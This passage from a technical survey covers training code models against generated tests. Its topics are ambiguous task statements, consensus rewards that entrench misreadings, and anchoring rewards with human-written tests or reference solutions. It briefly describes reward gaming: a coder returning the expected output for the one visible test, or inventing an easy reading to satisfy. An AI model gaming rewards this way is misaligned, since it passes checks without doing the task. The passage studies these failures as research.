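This result shows that a coder can learn well from rules instead of expected outputs. But Ma and colleagues also drew hidden checks from a reference proof, which gave the reward a trusted source that a tester relying on its own reading would lack. A proof guarantees only that the code meets the formal statement. If a model mistakenly wrote "less than" into that statement, the verifier would accept the wrong program and reject the right one.

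## Does listing a task's possible interpretations help?

A model that writes rules for a task still starts from its own interpretation of the task. A developer could instead have the model list several interpretations before it writes any code or tests, then look for an input for which those interpretations require different outputs. This works well when the model is uncertain which interpretation is correct. When it is confident in a wrong one, the correct interpretation is often missing from the list. Even if the list includes it, something outside the model still has to select it.

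### Finding an input that separates the readings

Take the task "return the k-th smallest value in the list". Most people count from one, so that k = 1 gives the minimum, but programmers often count from zero. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define ambiguity in a way that fits this case. A task is ambiguous for code generation if it has two plausible interpretations, I and J, whose programs F give different outputs on at least one input x:

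F_I(x) ≠ F_J(x)

Any such x is a distinguishing input. A system can search for one as follows:

1. It prompts a model to list readings and writes a program for each, or it samples several programs and treats each one as an implicit reading.
2. It runs the programs on many inputs and groups those that always give the same outputs.
3. It picks an input on which the groups differ.
4. It settles the right output from the task text, asks a person, or drops the task from training.

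Grouping by behaviour removes interpretations that differ only in wording. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does the same for a written list, using a prompt to make the model merge two interpretations if one answer would satisfy both.

The choice of input matters too. The k-th smallest task has a third reading, in which repeated values count only once:

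| Input | Count from one | Count from zero | Count from one, ignoring repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 5, 5, 5], k = 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| [4, 7, 9], k = 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| [3, 3, 8], k = 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| [3, 3, 3, 5, 8], k = 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Only the last input separates all three readings, so one correct answer to it settles the matter.

Sometimes the task text shows which interpretation is correct. For example, if it gives k's range as 1 to the length of the list, counting from zero can't be right, because the largest k would be past the end of the list. A worked example can also settle it if the interpretations give different outputs for that example's input. If the text doesn't help, asking the same model to choose will usually return its preferred interpretation.

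### Asking the user

Researchers first used this procedure to help programmers, who can say what they meant. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which generates programs and tests from a request and shows the user one test at a time. TiCoder discards programs that fail a test the user accepts or pass one the user rejects. If every program shares a misreading, a rejection can eliminate them all, which at least exposes the problem.

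A later paper, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), describes a variant in which the user supplies the correct output, so the model only has to find a good input. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. TiCoder favours tests on which the candidate programs behave differently. For example, if the task is "find the shared elements from two lists", it can show a test whose correct output depends on whether the result should keep duplicates.

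*ClarifyGPT* (2023) samples several programs and runs them on generated inputs. If the outputs differ, it groups the programs by output, takes one from each group, and has the model write a question about the difference. If the outputs are identical, it treats the task as clear and returns one of the programs, so it never produces a question about a misreading that every program shares.

*Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) presents a version of DeepSeek Coder fine-tuned to ask about unclear tasks instead of guessing. This approach assumes that someone will answer the questions correctly, which may not be true when training on generated problems. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) notes that studies of such systems mostly measured whether the final code improved, so they reveal little about which ambiguities a model can recognise.

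### What agreement hides

Sampling programs, like resampling tests, reveals a second interpretation only if the model sometimes follows it. The table extends the earlier calculation to larger samples and shows the chance that both interpretations appear when a task has two.

| Share of samples that follow the main reading | 8 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
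| 90% | 57% | 88% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 18% | 39% |

If a model interprets a task the same way 99% of the time, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the other interpretation. Grouping programs therefore finds ambiguities that the model resolves differently across samples, but misses most of the misreadings it makes consistently, which harm generated tests the most.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how much agreement can hide. They call the chance that two sampled programs give different outputs on a random input the model's incoherence. If each input has a single correct output, two programs that disagree can't both be right, so

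incoherence ≤ 2 × chance that a program's output is wrong

If the programs disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. But incoherence is also zero when they are all wrong in the same way, so agreement doesn't show that they are correct.

The researchers sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 inputs. Disagreement between programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. In the remaining tasks with errors, the programs gave the same outputs, some or all of which were wrong. With GPT-4o, increasing the number of programs from 10 to 50 raised the share of these tasks detected from 72% to 81% on MBPP and from 70% to 82% on HumanEval. The errors include coding mistakes as well as misreadings of the task. The study involved no training.

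Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each of 1,304 clear tasks in four ambiguous ways, and people checked about a quarter of the results. Five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, then wrote five programs for each version. Two programs from the same model counted as conflicting if they passed different tests. On the ambiguous versions, only 17% to 48% of pairs conflicted, depending on the model and the source of the tasks. Some of those conflicts were probably mistakes, since programs for the clear originals conflicted too. On the HumanEval+ tasks, for example, DeepSeek-V3's conflict rate was 7% for the originals and 17% for the ambiguous versions. The measure somewhat understates disagreement because it misses programs that fail the same tests with different outputs.

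*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a confident misreading. The task was to delete "repeating" connections from a graph, which could mean deleting every copy or all but the first. An example in the task showed that every copy should be deleted, but all 20 programs DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept the first.

Consensus training makes such cases more common. Over the three rounds of the "at most n" example, the chance that eight programs show both readings falls from 90% to 66% and then to zero. It therefore makes sense to look for disagreements and record them before training starts.

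### Does prompting for other readings do better?

The simplest prompt asks the model whether the task is ambiguous. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, about half of the tasks that models called ambiguous were the clear originals. Each comparison paired a clear task with an ambiguous one, so a model could match this precision by calling every task ambiguous, and Claude 3.5 came close to doing so. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) also found that code models can't reliably tell clear descriptions from unclear ones. The correlation between the models' answers and the correct ones ranged from −0.1 to 0.55, where 0 is no better than guessing. Some of the benchmark tasks labeled clear may be ambiguous, in which case a few of the answers counted as false alarms were correct.

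Agents that are just told to do a task tend to miss its ambiguity. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested five frontier coding agents on data-science tasks that didn't make clear which quantity to predict. The agents chose the wrong quantity on 39% to 63% of these tasks and never flagged the ambiguity.

Asking for a list of interpretations is closer to what a tester needs. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) had models list up to five interpretations of a question and answer each one. Some questions called for database queries, such as "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The table gives results for 131 ambiguous database questions, which had 2.3 valid answers on average.

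| Method | Valid answers found | Questions with every valid answer found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ten separate samples | 24.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted to list readings | 22.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted to list readings | 46.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, prompted to list readings | 50.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to list readings | 82.4% | 74.1% |

If every reading is equally likely to be intended, the middle column is also the chance that the list includes the intended reading. A model that gave exactly one valid answer to each question would score about 45%, so prompting GPT-5.4 for a list improved very little on that.

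Prompting helped more with questions about a passage of text. Qwen3 4B found every valid answer to 45.5% of ambiguous questions when it listed interpretations, compared with 18.7% from ten separate samples. Saparina and Lapata suggest that a list encourages variety because the model has its earlier interpretations in context, while separate samples can repeat each other.

The large gain came from reinforcement learning. On ambiguous questions, the reward was the share of valid answers that the list included. On clear questions, it was the share of listed answers that were correct, which discouraged the model from inventing alternatives. Training also required three times as many ambiguous questions as clear ones. Without this rebalancing, the model found every valid answer to only 9.2% of the ambiguous database questions. An earlier system, from *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), did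 so for 30.5% by prompting for the usual readings and using a second, trained model to add missing ones.

The skill carried over in part to a database benchmark that wasn't in the training data. The trained model found every valid answer to 49.1% of questions there, up from 9.3% for the same model with prompting alone. Gemma and Llama models also improved with the training. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to consider other readings. But the tasks weren't programs with generated tests, and the reward needed an answer key for every reading. The trained model also listed too many answers. On unambiguous questions about a passage, only 41% of its answers were correct. In a coding loop, each spurious reading could produce tests that reward the wrong program.

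### Repairing the task statement

Jia and colleagues used disagreements between sampled programs to rewrite the task. Their system, SpecFix, samples 20 programs, groups them by behaviour and checks each group against the examples in the task. It selects the largest group that passes every example. If no group does, it repairs a program from the largest group until that program passes. SpecFix then prompts the model to make a small edit to the task statement that favours the selected program's behaviour over the others. It repeats this up to three times.

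Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, SpecFix changed 24% of the statements in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The average share of generated programs that passed the hidden tests rose by 4.3 percentage points over the whole benchmarks. On the statements SpecFix changed, the pass rate rose from 38–58% to 52–72%. Simply asking each model to find ambiguities and adopt the most likely meaning instead lowered the pass rate for all three models on both benchmarks.

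Most of the gain depends on the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, rewriting statements only to reduce disagreement improved the pass rate by a relative 0.9%, rewriting them only to match the examples improved it by 4.2%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%. The examples are ground-truth tests, as they were in He and colleagues' system for writing properties. Without them, SpecFix would favour the most common reading, as a consensus reward does, and could write the model's misreading into the task statement.

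SpecFix edited tasks for models that were already trained and didn't train any model on the edited tasks. Still, one model's edits also improved other models' pass rates, by 9.6% on average, although a few combinations got worse.

### Listing versus outside information

Haeri and Ghelichi ran the experiment that best separates the act of listing from the information in the list. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), they gave coders a short ticket for each of several small Python functions, and wrote a fuller specification of about five rules and a hidden test suite for each. The tickets left out edge cases. For example, a function that limits a number to the range from lo to hi should raise an error if lo is greater than hi, but the ticket doesn't mention this.

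The tester, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote its tests without seeing the program, which was then repaired using the test failures. This was tried on eight tasks with three coders (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8). When the tester had only the ticket and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases, 62% of programs were correct after repair. When it had the rules, 100% were correct, and every coder gained 38 percentage points. On 12 tasks, the gain was 28 points with GPT-5.3-codex in every role and 19 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

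Haeri and Ghelichi looked for the source of the gain by varying what the tester received and counting how many of 30 buggy programs its tests caught.

| What the tester received | Buggy programs caught |
|---|---|
| Ticket | 0 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| Ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
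| Ticket, with an instruction to check properties on random inputs | 28 |
| Ticket and specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| Ticket and specification as a checklist | 30 |

Planning the cases added almost nothing. Turning the paragraph into a checklist caught three more bugs, but the paragraph alone provided nearly all of the benefit because it contained facts missing from the ticket.

The property-based tests did nearly as well without the specification, but 2 of their 15 sets rejected a correct program. A model can guess that an edge case needs special handling without being able to infer what the program should do. On three trickier tasks, tests written from the ticket gave false alarms in 33% of checks on correct code, while tests written from the specification gave none. All three sets of ticket-based tests required an error when converting column number 0 to an Excel column name, but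 the reference program returned an empty string. With functions from Python's standard library as the reference, the false alarm rates were 68% for tests written from the ticket and 0% for tests written from the specification.

Having the model write the missing rules itself did not help. When Sonnet 4.6 listed rules from the ticket alone, tests based on them caught 47% of the bugs with no false alarms. For the range function, it included a harmless rule about lo being equal to hi but missed the case where lo is greater. Asking for error and boundary conditions raised detection to 100%, but false alarms rose to 33% because the model invented requirements, such as that Roman numerals must be in capitals. In the same run, tests written with the edge-case prompt and no list caught every bug with no false alarms, so adding the list based on the ticket alone made the results worse.

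That run also weakens the headline result. It used the same tester model and the same buggy programs as the main experiment, where the edge-case prompt caught only 18 of the 30 bugs, but reached the model through a different service. The size of the gap therefore depends on the set-up.

The evidence is stronger for six tasks whose edge cases come mostly from published standards, such as the format of an internet address. One set of ticket-based tests caught 9 of 29 buggy programs, two sets together caught 15, and eight sets together still caught only 15. One set based on the specification caught all 29. The extra ticket-based tests kept checking the same obvious cases and never covered the missing rules, such as how to treat leading zeros in an address.

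A specification also protects against tests that copy the program's faults. When the tester could see the buggy program, its ticket-based tests caught none of the 24 bugs, down from 7. Tests based on the specification still caught all 24.

The experiment favored testers with the specification, because Haeri and Ghelichi wrote the main tasks themselves and left out of the tickets some of what the hidden suites checked. On 24 mostly clear HumanEval problems, tests from the specification caught 13 of 22 buggy programs and tests from the ticket caught 14. The study also measured the repair of small finished functions, not training. A missing rule is also somewhat different from a misreading. A tester that misreads "at most n" already has the information it needs, so a specification will help only if it states the requirement in words that the tester reads correctly.

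### Using the list in a training loop

None of these studies trained a coding model using both a list of interpretations and generated tests, but there are several ways to do it. Suppose a user asks for the k-th smallest element and means to count from one, but six of the model's eight programs count from zero. A consensus reward would favor the majority and train the model to count from zero.

With a separate reward for each reading, each program would state which reading it follows and be judged only on tests written for that reading. If half of the programs following each reading contain a mistake, four programs pass and four fail. Passing programs get an advantage of +1 and failing programs get −1. These cancel within each reading, so training discourages mistakes without favouring either reading. But if the programs that count from one contain more mistakes, training will also push the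 model toward counting from zero. Calculating advantages separately for each reading would avoid this. The list of readings must also be fixed before the coder starts, or the coder could invent one that is easy to satisfy.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to give several distinct answers and rewards them for how many belong to a known set of valid ones. For code, someone would have to provide that set. The reward encourages a model to keep producing both readings of an ambiguous task, but it doesn't teach the model which one people usually mean.

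Abstention, or dropping disputed tasks, is simpler. But if a developer dropped every task on which programs disagreed, the model would learn nothing from the rest. A better rule would drop a task only when the programs form two groups with several programs in each, since random mistakes usually produce different results. This prevents training from reinforcing the majority's reading, but the task is lost. The rule also misses tasks that the model consistently misreads, because no second group forms.

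The third option is to ask a person, but only about disputed inputs. For [3, 3, 3, 5, 8] and k = 3, a person can choose between 3, 5 and 8 without reading any code. The answer becomes a ground-truth test, so training favours the two correct programs. If 24% of the 103,280 problems that Lin and colleagues generated each needed one 30-second answer, the work would take about 200 hours. The approach in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* could reduce this by asking only when the expected benefit justifies the person's time. Some of the time should still go to randomly chosen tasks on which the programs agree, because they may all share a misreading that no one would otherwise check.

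## How far can a few human-written tests correct the rewards?

A developer with a limited number of ground-truth tests can spread them across all the training tasks or use them to cover a few tasks completely. The first option, a per-task anchor, gives every task at least one ground-truth test. The second, a dataset anchor, provides a handful of tasks with correct programs and tests for a training set of thousands.

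A per-task anchor can catch a misreading of its task. In the "at most n" example, all six wrong programs fail one human-written test with the list [3, 5, 5, 8], n = 5 and expected output 3, however many generated tests they pass. A dataset anchor can't do this for tasks it doesn't include. If a selection rule picks a correct program on nine of ten solved tasks, the developer learns that the rule is right about 90% of the time, but not which other tasks it gets wrong.

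Even a per-task anchor misses the misreading if its input gives the same output under both readings. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) describes a training task that gives three integers from 1 to 13 and asks for "bust" if their sum is at least 22 and "win" otherwise. The example in the task statement is 5, 7 and 9, which sum to 21, so the answer is "win" even for a program that wrongly requires more than 22. The two readings give different outputs only when the sum is exactly 22, which is true of 126 of the 2,197 possible inputs (5.7%). Three random tests would miss the misreading 84% of the time, and it would take about 50 to cut this to 5%, but a single test on 10, 7 and 5 would catch it.

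### Training with no anchor

ZeroCoder, the system from Fan and colleagues, needs no anchor in its basic form, so it shows what an anchor has to improve on. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the model writes programs and tests for 5,000 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The system keeps a task only if its passing matrix has a rank of at least 2, meaning that the rows show at least two genuinely different patterns of passes. This leaves roughly 1,000 to 1,400 tasks, depending on the model.
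2. During training, the system fills in a passing matrix for each task from eight programs and eight tests.
3. A selector, or selection rule, picks the consensus set of programs to reward.
4. The system draws one program from the consensus set and makes about 13 mutants, which are copies with one small change, such as a different operator.
5. The system scores each test against the consensus program and its mutants.

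The tester's reward is

reward = agreement + λ × share of mutants rejected − penalty

Agreement is 1 if the consensus program passes the test and 0 otherwise. The weight λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training, and the penalty is 1 for a test that won't run. Training alternates between updating the coder and updating the tester.

The filter in step 1 drops a task if all its programs and tests share a misreading, because every entry in the matrix is then 1 and the rank is 1. Training can then neither reinforce nor correct the misreading on that task. The "at most n" matrix has two groups of programs and a rank of 2, so the filter keeps that task.

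The mutation term is meant to prevent trivial tests that any program would pass. Suppose the consensus program for the "at most n" task counts values less than n, and the system makes four mutants. One uses ≤ instead of <, one adds 2 for each value, one subtracts 1 for each value, and one starts the count at 1.

| Test (n = 5) | Consensus program | Mutants rejected | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 1.5 |
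|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 5, 5, 8], expected output 1 (misreading) | passes | 4 of 4 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| [3, 4, 8], expected output 2 (right under both readings) | passes | 3 of 4 | 1.75 | 2.13 |
| [3, 5, 5, 8], expected output 3 (correct) | fails | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.13 |

The mutant with ≤ is the correct program. The first two tests would earn the same reward without the mutation term, but the term gives the tester more for the one that enforces the misreading, because that test also rejects the correct program. The term makes tests more sensitive to small departures from the consensus program, but it does not measure whether that program is correct.

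It was still essential to ZeroCoder's results. When Fan and colleagues removed it from the best version of their system, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average coding score fell from 42.2 to 35.3, barely above the untrained model's 34.7. Weak tests were probably a much bigger obstacle on these benchmarks than shared misreadings.

### Recalibrating the selector on ten solved tasks

Fan and colleagues tried three selectors: MaxPass, which counts passes; CodeT's group score; and B4. B4 is a Bayesian selector that considers different ways of dividing the programs and tests into right and wrong, and scores how well each division explains the matrix. Its two settings specify how rarely wrong programs are expected to pass wrong tests and how strongly to favour a large consensus set.

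To see whether these rules stayed reliable, the researchers measured the share of selected programs that failed the official tests on 300 training tasks. With fixed selectors, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose as training went on, which they call selector drift.

The remedy uses ten solved tasks as a dataset anchor. Before each training step, the current model writes programs and tests for the ten tasks. The system tries 80 combinations of B4's two settings and keeps the combination that most often selects a program passing the reference tests. This takes about 11 seconds of a 574-second step.

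Recalibration can't fix the "at most n" task, though. Suppose another task has the same passing matrix, but the group of six programs is right and the group of two is wrong. A selector that uses only the matrix has to make the same choice for both tasks. The solved tasks can show that the larger group is usually right, but they contain no information that distinguishes these two tasks.

### What ZeroCoder gained

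All the results in this table come from training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The score averages six results from four benchmarks.

| Training | Average coding score | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | |
| Coder only, tests written once before training | 31.1 | −10.4% |
| Coder only, fresh tests during training | 32.9 | −5.2% |
| Co-training, no labels, fixed selectors | 35.1 to 39.8 | up to +14.5% |
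| Co-training, ten solved tasks, fixed selectors | 35.0 to 37.4 | up to +8% |
| Co-training, ten solved tasks, recalibrated selector | 42.2 | +21.6% |
| Ground truth on every task | 43.2 | +24% |

These gains are good evidence that co-training can work despite shared errors. Measurements by Wang and colleagues help explain why. After they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with their own system for 100 steps, wrong programs passed correct generated tests 36.5% of the time and incorrect ones 9.1% of the time. At these rates, their formula for μ implies that correct programs should score higher than wrong ones whenever more than about 13% of the tests are right. When programs and tests share a misreading, that threshold rises to 50%. Consensus training with a poor tester can therefore succeed on most tasks and raise the average while still entrenching some misreadings.

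The matched comparison gave every selector the same ten solved tasks. The fixed selectors used these tasks only as a source of correct rewards, while the recalibrated selector also used them to set its selection rule. Recalibration scored higher on all three models, by 4.8 points on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 2.0 on Qwen3-4B and 1.4 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. So most of the benefit of the ten tasks seems to come from choosing a better rule rather than from the extra correct rewards.

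The exact sizes of these differences are less certain. The best selector without labels scored 39.8, but only 37.1 with ten correctly rewarded tasks added. Correct rewards shouldn't lower the score, so individual runs probably vary by a few points. About a third of the recalibrated model's gain comes from solving nine more of 60 introductory APPS problems. The one-point gap to full supervision is too small to interpret, and on Qwen3-4B the recalibrated system scored 0.4 points higher than the fully supervised one.

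The cause of the losses with a fixed tester is also unclear. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests became too weak as the coder improved. But the fixed-tester runs rewarded a program only if it passed every test, whereas co-training rewarded programs picked by a selector. Some of the loss could therefore come from false alarms rather than from leaving the tester untrained.

### Ground-truth tests on every task

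Wang and colleagues' system, CURE, uses ground-truth tests on every training task, though they describe it as training without any ground-truth code. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, points out that training without a reference program can still involve reference supervision.

In CURE, the coder's reward is the number of ground-truth tests its program passes. Generated tests don't affect it at all. The system counts a program as correct if it passes every ground-truth test, and uses these labels to reward the tester:

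- If all the correct programs pass a generated test, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose the "at most n" task comes with one ground-truth test, on [3, 5, 5, 8]. The six programs with the misreading fail it. If a generated test repeats the misreading, both correct programs fail it and all six wrong ones pass, so the test gets −6. A test with the right expected output gets +6. A consensus reward would reverse these signs.

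If the ground-truth test uses [3, 4, 8] instead, all eight programs pass and count as correct. Every program then gets the same reward and every generated test gets zero. With such a badly chosen test, the model learns nothing from the task, whereas a consensus reward would teach it the misreading.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 4,500 contest problems. On average, the share of problems solved on the first try rose by 5.3 percentage points and the accuracy of generated tests by 37.8 points. In a new training run on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they replaced the ground-truth tests in the reward with tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE. Over 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from ground-truth tests. A tester trained once with human-written tests could therefore reward other coders later, although those coders could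 still learn any misreadings the tester retained.

CoVer, the system from Nunez and Najafirad, also rewards the coder only on ground-truth tests, this time for the share it passes. It rewards a generated test for how much its result reveals about that share, using mutual information:

I = sum over e and v of P(e, v) × log( P(e, v) / (P(e) × P(v)) )

Here e is whether a program passes the generated test, and v is the share of ground-truth tests the program passes. A test that every program passes has I = 0, because its result gives no information about v. But mutual information alone doesn't distinguish a test that only correct programs pass from one that only wrong programs pass. In the "at most n" example, suppose the correct programs pass all the ground-truth tests and the wrong ones pass half. A generated test with expected output 3 then has I = 0.56, and so does one with expected output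 1, because each separates the two groups perfectly. CoVer therefore rewards a generated test only if the programs that pass it also tend to do better on the ground-truth tests. The test with expected output 1 fails this condition and gets zero reward.

CoVer raised the average share of problems solved from 30.2% to 35.9% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 35.8% to 42.9% on the 14B version. Training the 7B model only as a coder, with the same ground-truth tests, raised it to 33.5%. Training the coder alone therefore added 3.3 points, and training the tester as well added about 2.4 more. A repeat of the full 7B run scored 0.6 points lower, so the 2.4-point gain is probably real. CoVer took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 46 for the coder alone.

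Nunez and Najafirad then checked how far a developer could trust the trained tester without ground truth. This check used finished programs on held-out problems and involved no training.

| Generated tests passed | Share of programs that were correct |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 86.8% |
| 12 to 15 | 53.7% |
| 8 to 11 | 37.1% |
| 4 to 7 | 17.4% |
| 3 or fewer | 4.2% |

Programs that passed more tests were more likely to be correct, but 13.2% of those that passed all 16 were wrong. If these tests had supplied the reward, those wrong programs would have received full marks. This figure differs from the false agreement rate, which is a share of misread programs rather than of accepted ones. The 13.2% also includes errors unrelated to misreading. One wrong program was supposed to copy a list but made two names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changed the other. It failed four of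 the eight ground-truth tests but passed all 16 generated tests, because none of the generated tests made a copy, changed one list and then checked the other.

CoVer needs at least one ground-truth test per task. Nunez and Najafirad considered replacing those tests with a majority vote over the passing matrix, but left this to future work, partly because the vote would have to handle errors that the coder and tester share.

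### Reference solutions

A correct program can be a stronger anchor than a few tests, because it gives the right output for any valid input. The tester then mainly has to find useful inputs.

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduces UTRL, a system built around this idea. It trains two copies of Qwen3-4B, one as coder and one as tester, on 15,249 contest problems with reference solutions. The system discards any generated test that the reference solution fails. The tester is rewarded for writing valid tests and for the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one remaining test. The coder is rewarded for the share of remaining tests its programs pass. In the "at most n" example, the system would discard every test with expected output 1 before it could affect the coder.

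The trained coder solved 15.3% of 945 evaluation problems, compared with 15.9% for the same model trained on the dataset's own ground-truth tests. When the reward came from GPT-4o's tests instead, the coder solved less than 12%. A small tester checked against a reference solution was therefore more useful than a larger model from another company. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from wrong expected outputs and how much from weak inputs. UTRL's tester didn't improve noticeably after two rounds of training against the coder.

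*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both code and tests, using a method called Test Cases Scaling (TCS). In the first stage, a test earns a reward if its expected output matches the reference solution's. In the second, a wrong program that the model recently wrote must also fail the test. Starting with the second stage gave almost no rewards for many steps, because the model's tests rarely met both conditions. Unlike UTRL, TCS never uses generated tests to reward the coder and scores it only on the tests supplied with the dataset.

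TCS raised the LiveCodeBench score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 28.6% to 37.0%. The 1.5B version scored 20.6% with TCS, compared with 18.5% when trained on code alone. As with CoVer, learning to write tests seems to have improved the model's coding too.

Xu and colleagues also compared human-written and generated tests directly by using them to choose among 32 finished programs per problem. LiveCodeBench provides about 2.6 public tests per problem, and the model wrote 32 of its own.

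| Tests used to choose | 7B model before training | 7B model after TCS |
|---|---|---|
| 32 generated tests | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| Public and generated tests | 46.2% | 54.8% |

For the untrained model, the two or three human-written public tests alone gave 46.0%, better than 32 generated tests. Adding the generated tests to them made almost no difference. After training, the generated tests were much better, but adding the public ones still added 6 points.

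These systems differ greatly in how much outside information they use:

| System | Outside information | What rewards the coder |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroCoder | none, or ten solved tasks in total | consensus with generated tests |
| CURE and CoVer | ground-truth tests on every task | ground-truth tests only |
| UTRL | a reference solution for every task | generated tests that the reference solution passes |
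| TCS | a reference solution and at least 50 tests for every task | the dataset's own tests |

So the TCS results in particular provide little evidence about training with only one or two human-written tests per task. A reference solution also relies on its author having understood the task correctly. *LLM-Based Test Generation* states this assumption explicitly. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students shared misconceptions even about a carefully written specification.

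### What ten solved tasks can reveal

Ten solved tasks were enough to choose settings for a selector, but they are a poor way to look for misreadings. If a misreading affects a share r of tasks, the chance that a random sample of n tasks includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Share of tasks affected | Chance of appearing in 10 tasks | Chance of appearing in 100 tasks | Tasks needed for a 95% chance |
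|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

If none of ten tasks shows a misreading, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 26% on the true rate at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 tasks with no misreadings.

We can learn even less from ZeroCoder's ten tasks, because Fan and colleagues drew them from the tasks that had passed the rank filter. The filter excludes any task on which every program and test reflected the same misreading.

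Finding one example of a misreading may not change training much either. Suppose 5% of 1,400 training tasks contain "at most" and the model usually misreads it. If one of these tasks is in the anchor, the model gets a correct reward on that task but wrong rewards on about 70 others. When the system recalibrates the selector, the task counts for a tenth of the score, so the best setting is still the one that works on the other nine tasks.

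Estimating the false agreement rate takes even more tasks. If the model misreads 5% of tasks, a sample of 100 contains about five that it misread. Even if the generated tests accepted a wrong program on all five, the actual false agreement rate could be as low as 55%.

### Overfitting to the anchor

A selector can overfit when the system compares many settings on a few tasks. Suppose one setting selects a correct program on 80% of tasks and another on 70%. If their results are independent, the worse setting will match or beat the better one about 40% of the time on ten tasks and about 6% of the time on 100. In practice the risk is lower because both settings work from the same matrices. Fan and colleagues found that 50 or 100 solved tasks gave no clear improvement over ten, probably because many settings work about equally well.

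They also used the same ten tasks to reward the coder and to recalibrate the selector. If the coder learns to solve those tasks, almost any selector setting will pick a correct program for them, so they no longer help identify which settings work on other tasks. The recalibrated selector remained more accurate than the fixed ones on the 300 training tasks they tracked, so reusing the ten tasks doesn't seem to have done much damage in 150 steps. For a longer run, it would be safer to use separate tasks for the two purposes and replace them from time to time.

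Per-task anchors carry a different risk. If the task statement includes the only ground-truth test, a coder can earn full marks by returning the expected output for that one input. Keeping the test out of the prompt makes this harder. Testing more inputs also helps. Generated tests can provide those inputs, as long as the expected outputs come from a reference solution or a person.

### Where to spend human effort

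Writing one ground-truth test for each of the 103,280 problems that Lin and colleagues generated would take about 860 hours at 30 seconds each. A developer who can't spend that long could divide the effort between disputed inputs and a random sample of the tasks on which all the programs agree. If about 300 of those sampled tasks showed no misreadings, the misreading rate among all tasks with full agreement would be at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. However, the developer has to choose inputs near the boundaries in the task statement, because weaker tests could miss misreadings.

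Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a misreading of a particular phrase. If "at most" appears in 1% of tasks, a developer would have to sample 299 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one, while a text search finds them all. The developer could search for phrases that are easy to misread, such as "between", "k-th" and "at least", and write a boundary test for a few tasks that contain each one. If the model fails several tests for the same phrase, it makes sense to write ground-truth tests for the remaining tasks that contain it, or to drop those tasks from training.

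## Does training on an independent answer key remove the misreading?

The remedies so far all try to give training the right expected output for a task that the model misreads. Chauhan and colleagues tested the effect of doing this in a training loop. They planted two misreadings in a small model and varied the answer key, the output that training treats as correct for a given input. A key from a source without the misreading corrected most of one error in the best run and part of it in three others. The second error barely changed in most runs, and the corrected models made a new mistake.

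### The loop

The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, initially read "at most n" as "less than n" in about 12% of its answers and counted "the k-th smallest" from zero in about 5%. The researchers fine-tuned it on examples of both errors to make a strongly planted version and a weakly planted one. The strong version misread "at most" in 92% of its answers and the weak one in 75%. Both misread "the k-th smallest" at least 99% of the time. Some of the fine-tuning examples were programs, so the errors also appeared in the model's code.

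Each round of training had five steps:

1. The model received 3,000 requests for tasks on given topics, with 15% of them on each misread phrase. For each request it wrote a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it, and one call to the program with a particular input.
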